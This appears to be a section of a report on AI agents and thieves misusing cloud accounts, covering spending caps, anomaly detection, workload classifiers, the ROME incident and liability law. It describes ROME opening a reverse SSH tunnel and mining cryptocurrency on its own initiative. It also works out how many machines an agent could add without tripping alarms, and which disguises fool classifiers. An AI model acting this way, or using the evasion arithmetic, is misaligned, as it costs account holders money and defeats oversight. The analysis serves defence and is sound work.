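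The provider could also refuse new machines and new calls to expensive models without switching off existing machines or touching stored files. Tarnbrook would then keep paying its normal $83 an hour, plus the cost of anything the agent had already started. Somebody would still have to shut down the agent's machines, but it couldn't start more.

Services can also fail without a cap. Mandiant's accounting agent disrupted live business transactions while running up its bill, according to Help Net Security, whose summary doesn't explain how. The flood of calls may have crowded out legitimate ones. If so, stopping the agent early would have protected the business's operations as well as its money.

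Providers have at least some commercial reason to offer hard spending limits rather than only alerts. Goldstuck reports Garman saying that customers have paused promising agent projects because they couldn't be confident about the cost, and customers don't buy computing for a paused project. The Codex developer briefly wondered whether providers prefer alerts because they earn money from overruns, but dismissed the idea.

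A separate account doesn't solve the problem when the agent is a live service. If a company relies on an accounting agent to process payments, the payments stop when the agent reaches its spending cap. The company then has to decide how much it would pay to avoid an interruption. Suppose such an agent normally makes 300 calls on its busiest day, at about $3.30 each, and the company sets the daily cap at three times that day's cost. A loop like the one Mandiant described would reach the cap in under four minutes. The payments would stop, and an accountant would have to find the fault and restart the agent, but the company would have lost about $3,000 instead of $50,000.

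## Detecting unusual use, by the customer and by the cloud provider

An agent that stays below every cap, or runs on machines the company has already paid for, can continue until somebody notices it. Anomaly detection is meant to catch it sooner, using a program that learns an account's normal activity (its baseline) and raises an alarm when activity departs from it. Tarnbrook and its provider could each run such a program, but they see different information, and some of it arrives late.

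### Who sees what, and how soon

The customer and the cloud provider can both see spending, but cloud billing records can be a day old, and a thief can finish well within that time. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), which summarises research by Google and Mandiant, describes an attacker who used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, leaving the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. That is around $125,000 an hour, two and a half times the rate at which Mandiant's accounting agent spent money in its loop.

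Processor use shows up within seconds. Nvidia's AI chips keep counters of their activity, memory use and power draw. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of these counters once a second without measurably slowing the work. Tarnbrook can read them on its own machines, and some providers collect similar figures. These readings would be the best clue to the copy that the June agent left behind, because the four reserved machines normally sit idle at night and one of them no longer does. An AI company that keeps its chips busy day and night would have no idle period in which the extra use stood out.

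Providers measure how much data enters and leaves a customer's machines, partly because they sometimes charge for it. A firewall, which filters network connections, also records where each one goes and can raise an alarm almost at once. Tarnbrook sees these records if it has switched them on, but somebody still has to interpret them. Help Net Security describes an attacker who registered an internet address resembling that of one of the victim's internal machines, then sold the victim's AI access to paying customers through it. A person skimming a list of destinations could easily have missed it.

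Calls to the cloud service, such as a request to start a machine, appear in the customer's logs within minutes, along with the credential used. The size of a request is a poor guide to misuse, since one group tested stolen keys with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts. An alert for any key used from an unfamiliar address would have been more likely to catch them. Other intruders created new accounts to keep their access and disguised one as an internal tool for reducing bills. But a program that starts a copy of itself on a machine that is already running makes no call to the cloud service, so these logs don't record it.

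The agent's logs are the most detailed record, covering the task, the model's output and every command. Normally only the organisation that deployed the agent has them. In June, Tarnbrook could find out from the log why its agent requested forty machines, provided someone read it before Monday. In September, Tarnbrook has no such log.

### The ROME incident

The experimental agent ROME diverted processors from its training to mine cryptocurrency. It is the best-described case in which the customer and the cloud provider each held a different part of the evidence. A team affiliated with Alibaba was training ROME by reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts tasks repeatedly and the training favours whatever earns a reward. To do the tasks, ROME ran commands on Alibaba Cloud machines, inside a sandbox meant to contain it.

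The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes the incident in a section on safety data. The team had to meet urgently early one morning after Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

The researchers first treated this as a conventional security incident. They suspected misconfigured rules for outgoing traffic or an intruder, and both were reasonable guesses. Trend Micro's earlier report, *cryptojacking attacks target alibaba ecs instances*, describes several groups that broke into Alibaba Cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency. The groups tried to uninstall the security program that comes with each server, which shows the risk of relying on a monitor that runs on the machine it monitors.

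But the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals across several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its own system measurements and training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs for those episodes showed the agent starting the commands that produced the traffic.

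In one episode, ROME opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. SSH is a standard way to log in to a remote machine. Firewalls usually block strangers who try it from outside, but ROME made the connection from inside, which gives whoever is at the other end a way in. The agent had also used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. ROME had not been told to do either, and neither was needed to complete its tasks. The researchers call both actions side effects of an agent using tools freely under reinforcement learning.

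The paper doesn't mention access to billing accounts or cryptocurrency wallets, or where any mined coins went. Some retellings added wallets, such as elbalad.news' *وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي في علي بابا يتهرّب من القيود*, which describes ROME as part of a scheme that gives agents digital wallets with budgets, and attributes this to Axios. The Axios article it seems to rely on, *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, contains no such claim. An agent with a wallet or a billing account could buy more machines, but as far as the paper shows, ROME only misused the machines it had been given.

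This is the team's own description, and it leaves out the number of processors, the hours of mining and the delay before the first alert, so nobody can work out how quickly the firewall caught the mining. The firewall detected the unusual traffic but could not have identified the training episode responsible. The team found it in the agent's logs, which it had been recording all along but had no reason to check before the alert. Spending seems to have played no part in the discovery, although the researchers say the mining raised their costs.

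### How large a rise an alarm ignores

An alarm based on spending needs a threshold, which engineers often set in standard deviations, a measure of how much a number usually varies around its average. Suppose a company spends an average of $33,000 a day, or about $1 million a month, with a standard deviation of $3,300. If the alarm sounds at three standard deviations above the average, the threshold is $33,000 + 3 × $3,300 = $42,900. On a day of otherwise average spending, an increase of up to $9,900 would not set off the alarm.

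At $3 per processor-hour, a machine with eight processors costs $24 an hour, or $576 a day. The ignored $9,900 would pay for 17 of these machines for a day.

An agent that took all 17 would still be gambling, because the company's own spending goes up and down. If daily spending follows a normal distribution and each day is independent of the last, the chances are as follows:

| Machines added | Extra cost a day | Chance of an alarm on any one day | Chance of at least one alarm in 30 days |
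|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 0.1% | 4% |
| 4 | $2,304 | 1% | 28% |
| 8 | $4,608 | 5% | 81% |
| 17 | $9,792 | 49% | Almost 100% |

An agent that used 17 machines for one night would escape detection about half the time, and one that used four machines for a month would probably escape it too. The alarm works against an agent that uses many machines for a long time.

Most real baselines also move, since companies grow. Suppose the program compares each day with the average of the previous 30, and the agent adds one machine a week. The average trails the agent's spending by only about $1,300, far less than the $9,900 needed. After a year the agent would have 52 machines costing nearly $30,000 a day. Someone in finance would see that the bill had almost doubled, but might attribute it to growth.

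Lowering the threshold to two standard deviations would reduce the largest rise that triggers no alarm to $6,600, or 11 machines, but it would increase false alarms from one every two years to about eight a year.

Tarnbrook is much easier to protect. It normally spends $2,000 a day, so if its spending varies by the same 10%, one extra machine at $720 a day would put it more than three deviations above the average. Forty machines would have been obvious once the figures arrived.

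### Why most alarms are false

A provider that watches every customer has a harder problem, because nearly all of them are doing nothing wrong. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent or a thief misuses an account on one account-day in 10,000. A detector catches 90% of those days and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

In a million account-days there are 100 bad ones, and the detector catches 90. There are also 999,900 good ones, and it flags 9,999 of them. So the share of alarms that are real is

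90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%.

A provider with a million accounts would get these 10,089 alarms every day. Checking them at ten minutes each would take about 1,700 hours, and fewer than 1% would be real. This result depends heavily on the assumed share of account-days that are bad. If it were one in 1,000, about 8% of alarms would be real.

A better detector helps mainly by raising fewer false alarms. Catching all 100 bad days instead of 90 would barely change the share of alarms that are real. To make half the alarms real, the provider would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.009%, or one good day in 11,000.

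The provider could get closer by combining signals. If it required a second signal with the same error rates, and the two signals' errors were independent, it would catch 81 of the 100 bad days and raise about 100 false alarms. Roughly 45% of alarms would then be real. But the errors aren't independent, because an honest company that starts a big project spends more, uses more processors and moves more data at the same time.

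The same detector is useful to a single customer. Tarnbrook would get three or four false alarms a year, and an engineer could settle each one by asking a colleague. The share of alarms that are real is no higher than it is for the provider, but there are few to check, and the people checking them know what the company is working on.

### Giving every job an owner

A customer can improve detection further by matching each running job to a task that somebody approved and investigating any job without a match. An unapproved job can then stand out even if it is small and looks ordinary.

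If the company that spends $33,000 a day can match 95% of this to approved tasks, the unexplained remainder averages $1,650. If that remainder also varies by 10%, a rise of three standard deviations is only $495, less than the cost of one machine for a day. The agent that could previously run 17 machines without standing out can no longer run even one.

The match has to come from something the agent doesn't control, because an agent that can write its own labels can copy one from a legitimate job. Scheduling software that starts jobs only against an approved task number is safer, and separate identities for agents make the matching easier. The method works much better against an agent that arrived from outside than against one that is doing more than its job requires. Nobody at Tarnbrook has approved anything for the September intruder, but the forty machines in June belong to the forecasting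 task, which is real. To catch that kind of overuse, the task needs an allowance of machine-hours as well as a name.

Tarnbrook could treat network traffic similarly by denying outgoing connections to any destination it hasn't listed. A training server may need to reach only a data store, a code repository and a source of software updates. The normal number of refused connections would then be close to zero, so even one would be worth investigating. Such a rule would have blocked ROME's tunnel and its mining software's outside connections, and logged the agent's first attempt.

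Somebody has to maintain the list, and engineers whose work is blocked will ask for exceptions. The agent can also still reach anything on the list. In Mandiant's test, the manipulated assistant sent code to GitHub, which the company had approved. Tarnbrook's agent has to reach the company that hosts its model, so a copy of the agent on the same machine could reach that company too.

### What the provider already measures

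Cloud providers keep billing records. Heim and colleagues found that they also record power consumption and the traffic between machines, to keep their data centres running properly. Some also record how heavily each AI chip and its memory are used. Customers can do little to falsify the billing records. They can change their programs to disguise the other measurements, though this would probably slow the programs down. Providers normally can't inspect the code, data or settings of a training run.

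A provider could use such measurements to attempt what Heim and colleagues call workload classification, an informed guess at the kind of job a machine is doing. It might first separate AI from graphics or scientific computing, and then separate training a model from running a finished one (inference). The largest training runs in 2024 were fairly distinctive because they kept tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular patterns of traffic among the machines and little traffic to the internet.

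Heim and colleagues thought classification was probably feasible for very large jobs. Researchers had already reached 95% accuracy in classifying more than 3,000 jobs, but they had mostly run those jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. Heim and colleagues also warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high, given the consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator.

They also suggested asking large customers to declare what they are running, so that the provider could compare the declaration with its measurements, much as a customer can match jobs to tasks. If a customer has declared that a group of servers is for training, mining on them contradicts the declaration, even if the amount is normal for the account.

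### How accurate classification has become

By 2025, several groups had shown that a classifier could distinguish AI from other computing when nobody was trying to disguise the work. That year, Chen and colleagues looked for anomalies in measurements from more than 30 AI models, without using labelled examples. Rahman and Tajdari then tested the harder case, in which the customer disguises the job.

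The researchers ran training, inference and other workloads, including cryptocurrency mining, a total of 1,404 times on nine kinds of Nvidia chip. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and a 3.06% false-positive rate, and five seconds of measurements were almost as good as thirty. They then devised 20 families of disguise, such as mixing training with inference or slowing the chip down, and tested the classifier on each family without having trained it on that family. Average accuracy fell to 92.2%, and accuracy on the most difficult disguises ranged from 43% to 87%.

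A provider can't apply these figures directly to its own customers. About 62% of the runs in the experiment were training, so most alarms were bound to be right. If only one job in 10,000 were forbidden training, the same classifier would flag about 306 permitted jobs for each forbidden one. Rahman and Tajdari point out that the threshold is adjustable. A regulator looking for secret training might accept many false alarms, while a cloud provider would probably set the threshold higher to avoid flagging legitimate customers, and would then miss more of the forbidden jobs.

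The counters are also vulnerable because software reads them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, note that whoever controls that software could report invented values or replay measurements from a harmless job. A cloud customer normally doesn't control the provider's software layer, so this weakness matters most when the provider relies on readings from inside the customer's machine, or when the AI company owns the data centre.

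Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip and measured the current ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models the classifier hadn't been trained on. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by between 28% and 69%. They tested the detector on each disguise after training it on the others, and it caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. The fourth disguise trained only a small add-on to the model and mixed those updates with ordinary inference. The detector caught it between 48% and 88% of the time, and adding a rule that looked for a brief dip in power raised that to at least 98%. They tested only one chip, so the results may not hold for other hardware.

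A power sensor on every chip would be expensive. A single meter for the whole building would be cheaper, but it would measure only the combined power use of all jobs. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models this total as one dominant job plus a background of smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, and tries to classify the dominant job as training or inference. An agent that had taken a few machines would be part of the background rather than the job being classified.

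These studies were designed to check compliance with rules on AI training, which is a different question from Tarnbrook's. Its forty machines in June were training a forecasting model, so a perfect classifier would have correctly labelled the work as training. A full copy of an agent's model does inference, as any customer's chatbot does, so telling the two apart takes more detailed measurement. According to Rahman and Tajdari, a system called WAVE can distinguish kinds of inference with 87% to 93% accuracy, but the measuring tool adds at least 1,200% to the running time, so an hour's work would take at least thirteen hours.

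Intruders already benefit from this gap. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds*, reports that China-linked hackers have been running AI inside the clouds they break into. This gives them the victims' computing power and reduces outside monitoring.

### Notice, throttling and suspension

A provider that suspects misuse can tell the customer, slow the account down or shut it off. The provider needs better evidence for each step than for the one before.

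Notifying customers takes little effort, so a provider can do it on incomplete evidence, as Amazon did in November 2026. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, attackers had spent about a month using AI agents to steal keys from poorly protected AI applications. The stolen keys paid for the model calls that the agents used to search for more keys. On 5 November, some of the agents sent requests to decoys that Amazon runs, and the requests contained the agents' working notes, including a list of hundreds of targets. Amazon notified the AWS customers that might be affected, but stressed that the attackers had not necessarily broken into every target on the list.

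The decoys avoided the base-rate problem because Amazon didn't have to pick out odd behaviour among millions of honest accounts. A customer can do the same on a small scale by leaving a fake key in a folder that its employees have no reason to open. Any attempt to use the key almost certainly comes from an intruder or an agent acting outside its task.

Throttling limits the damage while somebody investigates. Heim and colleagues compare it to a bank holding a suspicious payment for review. Tarnbrook's provider could refuse further machines, or limit the rate of calls to a model, without shutting down anything already running. This would stop an agent from expanding, though it would keep what it already has. If the alarm turned out to be false, the customer would have lost some time on a new project.

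Suspending an account stops everything in it, including whatever the customer's business depends on. Under the assumptions of the second illustration, a provider that suspended an account at every alarm would shut down 111 honest customers for each real case. If each wrongful suspension cost the customer $20,000 in lost business, the provider would cause about $2.2 million of harm to stop one incident. That could be worth it for an agent attacking a hospital, but not for one wasting $28,800 a day. Customers would also leave a provider that often suspended accounts wrongly.

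Suspending a verified business is rarely necessary, because somebody there can remove the problem more precisely. One underground service that resells stolen AI access has announced several outages to its subscribers. Google's researchers think this was probably because victims had discovered the thefts and revoked the keys.

A verified contact saves time here. Suppose the provider asks the contact about each alarm, and 99% of honest customers recognise their own activity. About 100 of the 9,999 false alarms would remain, alongside the 90 real ones. Nearly half the remaining alarms would then be real, which may justify a firmer response. A second, independent signal would work about as well, but the provider's own signals tend to be wrong at the same time. The provider could automate the first message and keep its staff for customers who deny the activity or don't reply.

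The provider's question has to be specific. If the provider asks Tarnbrook in June whether it is running a forecasting job, the engineer will truthfully say yes, but will say no if asked whether the company meant to rent forty machines at $1,200 an hour. The provider also has to use a channel the agent can't reach. An agent or thief with enough access could delete a warning email or replace the contact details in the account settings, so a phone number that nobody can change without a second person's approval is safer.

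If nobody answers on a Saturday night, I think the provider should throttle the account first and suspend it only if it is harming others or the losses are growing fast. The customer could tell the provider in advance what it may switch off in that situation. Tarnbrook would presumably protect its route planning and let the provider switch off everything else.

### The privacy objection

Customers may reasonably worry that a provider watching for rogue agents will also learn when they train a new product, how large it is and how busy their business has become. Governments may want the same information. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts.

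Technical measurements can also reveal more than they seem to. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers recovered the structure and weights of AI models from physical signals, and others in which researchers reconstructed users' text from how a model switched between its internal parts.

The usual reply is that providers already collect most of the data for billing and maintenance, and can detect much without opening a customer's files. Heim and colleagues want clear terms on how a provider collects, stores and uses the measurements. They suggest that providers report to a government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. In most of the cases here, the provider can alert the customer whose data it is, without involving a government. Tarnbrook, for example, would have little reason to object to being told about forty machines it doesn't know it has.

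I find this reply convincing for coarse information, such as the number of machines, the hours they run and how busy they are, but less convincing as the measurements get finer. To tell an intruder's model from the customer's own, a provider would need detail that might also expose what the customer is doing.

Confidential computing may eventually ease this conflict. It uses protected areas inside a chip to let a customer prove one fact about a job, such as which approved program is running, without showing the provider anything else. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that these methods had not yet been fully validated in real use. The same protection would hide an agent that had got inside, so the provider would depend even more on the customer to notice what the machines were doing.

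## Who pays and who is liable when the agent misuses the account

Even if someone notices the agent quickly, the computing it has already used must be paid for. If it also damaged another company's systems, that company will want compensation. A contract mostly determines who pays for the computing, while liability for the damage depends on tort law. Whether the prospect of either payment makes a company more careful beforehand is a separate question.

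### The bill follows the account

The 1 June 2026 version of the AWS customer agreement (AWS, 2026) makes the customer responsible for "all activities that occur under your account", whether or not the customer authorised them and whether an employee or a stranger carried them out. The only exception is activity that AWS caused by breaching the agreement.

If Tarnbrook's provider used these terms, Tarnbrook would owe the $72,000 from June and whatever the intruder spent in September. The clause mentions the customer's "agents", presumably meaning people and companies that act for the customer, but it covers all activity, whether or not a language model counts as an agent.

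Other terms make the bill hard to contest. The customer must pay without deducting anything it thinks AWS owes it, so Tarnbrook would have to pay first and dispute the charges afterwards. AWS may charge interest of 1.5% a month on late payments, or $1,080 a month on $72,000. It also excludes liability for lost profits and limits most claims against it to what the customer paid for the relevant services over the previous twelve months, but there is no such limit on what the customer must pay for its account's usage.

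AWS can suspend an account immediately on notice if it reasonably decides that the account poses a security risk or that its use could be fraudulent. The customer still owes any fees that AWS chooses to bill for the suspension period.

Google Cloud's terms in force in April 2026 make the customer responsible for the security of its keys and for "any use of its Account". The customer must also make commercially reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised use and promptly report any it discovers. Under these terms, Google refunds only billing inaccuracies that it decides are its own fault, and only as credit for more services. A bill run up with a stolen key isn't inaccurate in that sense, because it correctly records what the thief used.

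### The $82,000 key

Such terms can expose a small company to large charges. In February 2026, somebody used the key of a company of three software developers in Mexico to generate images and text with Google's Gemini models. The charges came to $82,314.44 in 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. The company normally spent about $180 a month on Gemini. The charges averaged about $1,700 an hour, more than Tarnbrook's forty machines cost.

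The developers deleted the key, switched off Gemini, opened a support case and reported the theft to the FBI. A Google representative cited the company's "shared responsibility model", under which customers must secure their own credentials. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that Google had not offered to adjust the bill, and that the developers feared paying even a third of it could make them insolvent. No published report seems to give the final outcome.

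It isn't clear that the developers were careless. Some commenters claimed that the developers had put the key in a public code repository, but the developers disputed this. Others blamed Google for changing what its keys could do. Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky high AI costs for startup* reports that 2,863 publicly visible Google keys also worked for Gemini.

In *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, a post on Google's AI forum, a customer says that somebody ran up about $19,000 in Gemini charges using a key the organisation had created for Google Maps in 2018. After two months, support staff were still asking for "5 to 7 more business days". This is only the customer's side, but if it is right, a fairly harmless key became dangerous years later without the customer doing anything.

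### Should the provider absorb the loss?

The Mexican developers argued that a jump from $180 to $82,000 was obvious abuse, and that Google should have halted the charges until somebody confirmed them. This is reasonable, because the provider can refuse a request when it arrives, while the customer may not learn of it until later. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, so card companies have a strong reason to detect fraud. The cloud agreements leave the loss with the customer, which weakens the provider's reason to prevent it.

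The objection to making the provider pay for every theft is that customers decide where to keep their keys and would have less reason to guard them. A dishonest customer could also run a large job and then claim that a thief had done it. Agents make such claims harder to disprove, since an agent working for the customer and one working for a thief may use the same key in much the same way.

A provider could avoid most of this by letting the customer set a spending limit and absorbing any charges above it. If the Mexican company had set a limit of $500, it would have owed $500 and Google would have lost the other $81,814 in charges. Nobody would need to prove a theft, because what the customer owed would depend only on the charges and the limit. Google would also have a strong reason to enforce its limits promptly. Customers who feared an interruption in service more than a large bill could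 decline to set a limit.

At present a customer mostly has to rely on the provider's goodwill, as when AWS reduced the hobby-network operator's bill to $1,894. Providers have some reason to be generous even without a rule, because a company that goes bankrupt won't pay its full bill anyway.

### Why an AI agent isn't an agent in law

Suppose Tarnbrook's June agent also tried to get better weather data for its forecasts. It sent so many requests to a small weather company's website that the site failed for a day, and the company lost $40,000 in sales. The weather company has no contract with Tarnbrook, so the account terms don't help it.

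In law, an agent is a person or organisation that agrees to act on someone else's behalf and under their control. The agent owes duties of its own, and people can sue it for the harm it causes. Software can't agree in this sense, and it has no property from which to pay damages. Tarnbrook is the AI agent's principal in the sense that it deployed the agent, but that alone doesn't make the legal rules on principals apply.

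If a Tarnbrook employee had negligently crashed the weather company's site while doing her job, Tarnbrook would normally have to pay even if it had trained and supervised her well. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. The rule requires that an employee committed a legal wrong, which software can't do. A court might extend the rule to AI by analogy. Otherwise the weather company will generally have to show that Tarnbrook itself was careless, which is harder.

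### Whose contract did the agent make?

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two programs can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The act's term for these programs is "electronic agents", but its official commentary treats them as tools whose results bind the people who use them.

The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a model law on automated contracting in 2024 that treats systems whose behaviour is hard to predict in a similar way. The model law has no legal force until a country enacts it. In the accompanying guide, UNCITRAL (2025) describes automated systems as tools with "no independent will or legal personality".

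The model law first applies any procedure the parties have agreed on for deciding whose action it was. If they agreed on none, it attributes the action to the person who used the system for that purpose. A court would look at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited, among other things. The user can't escape attribution merely because the result was unexpected. Under this rule, the request for forty machines was Tarnbrook's, although nobody there had thought of making it.

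UNCITRAL also offers countries an optional article under which the other party can't rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Tarnbrook would probably fail on the first condition, because it gave the agent permission to start machines in any region. It would have a better argument on the second, because a provider that had seen the account use four AI machines might well be expected to know that Tarnbrook didn't anticipate forty more on a Friday evening.

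But the optional article applies only if the parties haven't agreed otherwise, and a provider could argue that they did so in its account terms. The article would then give Tarnbrook little help with the cloud bill. It could help more if an agent accepted an absurd price from a supplier with whom Tarnbrook had no detailed contract.

Neither rule fits the September intruder well. UNCITRAL distinguishes attribution from authentication, which concerns whether a message really came from its apparent sender. The intruder's requests appeared to come from Tarnbrook but didn't. UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce addresses that problem and sometimes lets a recipient rely on an unauthorised person's message. For the cloud bill, the account terms probably lead to the same result more directly.

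These laws also don't settle the weather company's claim, because identifying the person behind an action is, according to UNCITRAL, normally only a first step towards deciding liability. Even for contracts, legislation may take a while. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* says lawmakers will probably be busy with other priorities, and offers model clauses, developed with UNCITRAL, as a quicker solution. The legal scholar Kern asks whether the new model law provides a comprehensive framework for AI in international contracts. The law covers only forming and performing contracts, so it doesn't apply when an agent harms a stranger.

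### Proving that the deployer was careless

The weather company would therefore probably sue for negligence. Under California's negligence rule, as summarised in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care in managing their property or person. In general, the weather company would have to prove that Tarnbrook owed it a duty of care, that Tarnbrook breached that duty, and that the breach caused a loss that the law compensates.

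The easiest part of a negligence claim to prove would probably be that Tarnbrook failed to take reasonable care. It let an agent send unlimited requests to strangers' websites over a weekend when nobody was watching it, and a limit on outgoing requests would have cost almost nothing. Security guidance that recommends narrow permissions and monitoring for agents would help the weather company argue that a reasonable business would have done more. The same guidance could protect a company that had followed it, because negligence law doesn't make people pay for accidents that happen despite reasonable care.

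A bigger obstacle is that courts in many places are reluctant to compensate financial losses in negligence when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. The weather company lost only sales, so its claim might fail even if Tarnbrook had clearly been careless. The claim would be stronger if the agent had destroyed the company's data, and stronger still if the failure had injured somebody.

Tarnbrook could also blame the company that built the agent or its model. National Law Review says an incident may be caused by the model, the application, the hosting or the customer's own choice of permissions. It advises customers to settle responsibility in the contract, with approval requirements, audit rights and a duty to report incidents. It adds that vendors should not be able to market agents as ready for business use while disclaiming meaningful responsibility for their unauthorised actions.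 A small customer like Tarnbrook may have little chance to negotiate such terms, so it could end up paying for a fault in another company's model.

### Saying that the AI did it alone

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI can't argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule is in *Civil Code section 1714.46* and comes from *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026.

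The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this argument, but it cited one attempt. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a passenger that he could buy a full-price ticket to travel to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

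The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They worried that courts might exclude any evidence about an AI system, including evidence that the defendant could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else was partly to blame. The enacted California law expressly allows defendants to present such evidence.

The law is therefore narrow, as the law firm Baker Botts also observes. A supporter told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill would not make a claimant's case easier to prove. If the weather company sued in California, Tarnbrook could not argue that the agent had acted alone, but it could still argue that it had taken reasonable care, or that nobody could have expected a forecasting agent to overload a weather site.

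The law covers even less of what happened in September. Tarnbrook didn't develop, modify or use the intruder's agent in any ordinary sense, and it could truthfully argue that somebody else's agent did the damage. The law does apply to the developer of the intruder's model, and would remove one of the developer's defences. But a claimant would still have to trace the model to its developer and show that the developer was at fault.

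No published court decision seems to have dealt with an agent that misused a cloud account yet. The Air Canada case gives only limited guidance because it concerned a company's own website and a small refund.

### When the host is a victim too

If the September agent uses Tarnbrook's machines to break into a retailer and delete its stock records, Tarnbrook is at fault only for poor security, if at all, such as publishing the key or giving it too many permissions.

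Courts are generally cautious about making one person pay for another's crime, but they are more willing when the crime was foreseeable. The traffic that reached Symantec's decoy suggests that strangers' attempts to misuse an exposed service are now quite foreseeable. The retailer would have a weaker case if the intruder had used a flaw nobody knew about, but might have a stronger one against a company whose application ran code from anyone, like the application the July agents used as a relay.

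If the provider calls Tarnbrook about the intruder on Saturday and Tarnbrook leaves it running until Monday, Tarnbrook will find it much harder to argue that Sunday's damage was unforeseeable. Notifying a host therefore gives it a legal reason to act, as well as the information it needs.

Tarnbrook might also have to pay if the retailer sued AWS over the attack. The account terms require customers, as far as the law allows, to cover AWS's losses from third parties' claims over activities under their accounts, so AWS could ask Tarnbrook to pay for its defence and any damages. The general limit on liability doesn't apply to this obligation. A court might not enforce the obligation in full if AWS had contributed to the harm, but a small company could run out of money before the court decided.

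The model's developer is sometimes a better target for a claim. If the agent escaped from a company that was testing it, that company chose the test and the safeguards and may have had earlier warnings. In July, OpenAI resumed testing two days after taking a compromised system offline, and a claimant would ask why. If a criminal downloaded an openly published model, its developer would have a stronger defence because it had no control over what the criminal did next.

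### A precaution that only the richer firm buys

So far the law has divided up losses after they happened. It could also prevent some losses if companies spent money on precautions to avoid paying damages later.

Suppose a company's agent has a 5% chance each year of causing $1 million of harm to others. For $20,000 a year, the company could narrow the agent's permissions and have somebody on call at weekends, which would cut the chance to 1%. If the company always has to pay for the harm, these precautions reduce its expected liability from $50,000 to $10,000 a year. That saves $40,000 for $20,000, so the company takes them.

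If the company has only $300,000, it can pay at most that much after the accident, and the victims bear the rest of the loss.

| | Company that can pay $1 million | Company with $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected liability without the precaution | $50,000 | $15,000 |
| Expected liability with the precaution | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| Saving | $40,000 | $12,000 |
| Cost of the precaution | $20,000 | $20,000 |
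| Buys the precaution? | Yes | No |

The precaution prevents just as much harm in both cases, but the poorer company would spend $20,000 to save itself $12,000. With these numbers, a company needs at least $500,000 before the precaution is worth buying. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem, where "judgment-proof" means unable to pay what a court orders.

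The example assumes that the company pays for the harm no matter how careful it was. Under negligence law, a company that took reasonable care would pay nothing, so the precaution would remove all of its expected liability. The poorer company would then save $15,000, still too little to justify buying the precaution. The minimum wealth at which a company buys it would fall to $400,000.

Real companies may be more careful than this, because their owners don't want to lose a business they have spent years building and customers avoid companies that have caused serious harm. Companies may also be less careful, because the risk is hard to estimate. Nobody at Tarnbrook could say whether its agent has a 5% or a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster. A company that guessed 0.5% would expect the precaution to save it at most $5,000, and would not buy it even if the company could pay for the full harm.

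Large companies can also be judgment-proof if the harm is large enough. A company with $5 billion whose agent caused $50 billion of damage could pay only a tenth of it, so liability is weakest for the disasters that people worry about most.

The cloud bill has the same weakness. The Mexican developers said that paying a third of $82,314 could have made them insolvent. They could not have paid much more if a thief had used their key for another week, so the threat of a larger bill would have given them little extra reason to protect the key.

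### Would insurance solve it?

The usual reply is to require companies to buy liability insurance. If the poorer company had to carry $1 million of cover, an insurer that broke even would charge it $50,000 a year without the precaution and $10,000 with it. The precaution costs $20,000 and would save $40,000 in premiums, so the company would take it, and victims would receive full compensation.

This depends on whether the insurer can see the precaution. An insurer can check whether an agent has its own role, whether a hard cap applies and whether someone answers the phone on weekend nights. It can't easily check whether engineers give the agent wider permissions before a deadline. If the insurer charged the same premium either way, the insured company would have even less reason to take care than it had without insurance.

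Insurers often deal with this by making the customer pay the first part of any loss. If the company had to pay the first $100,000, the precaution would save it 4% of that, or $4,000. The saving would not cover the cost of the precaution unless the company had to pay the first $500,000, and it has only $300,000. For a company this poor, the insurer has to inspect the precautions or make them a condition of the policy.

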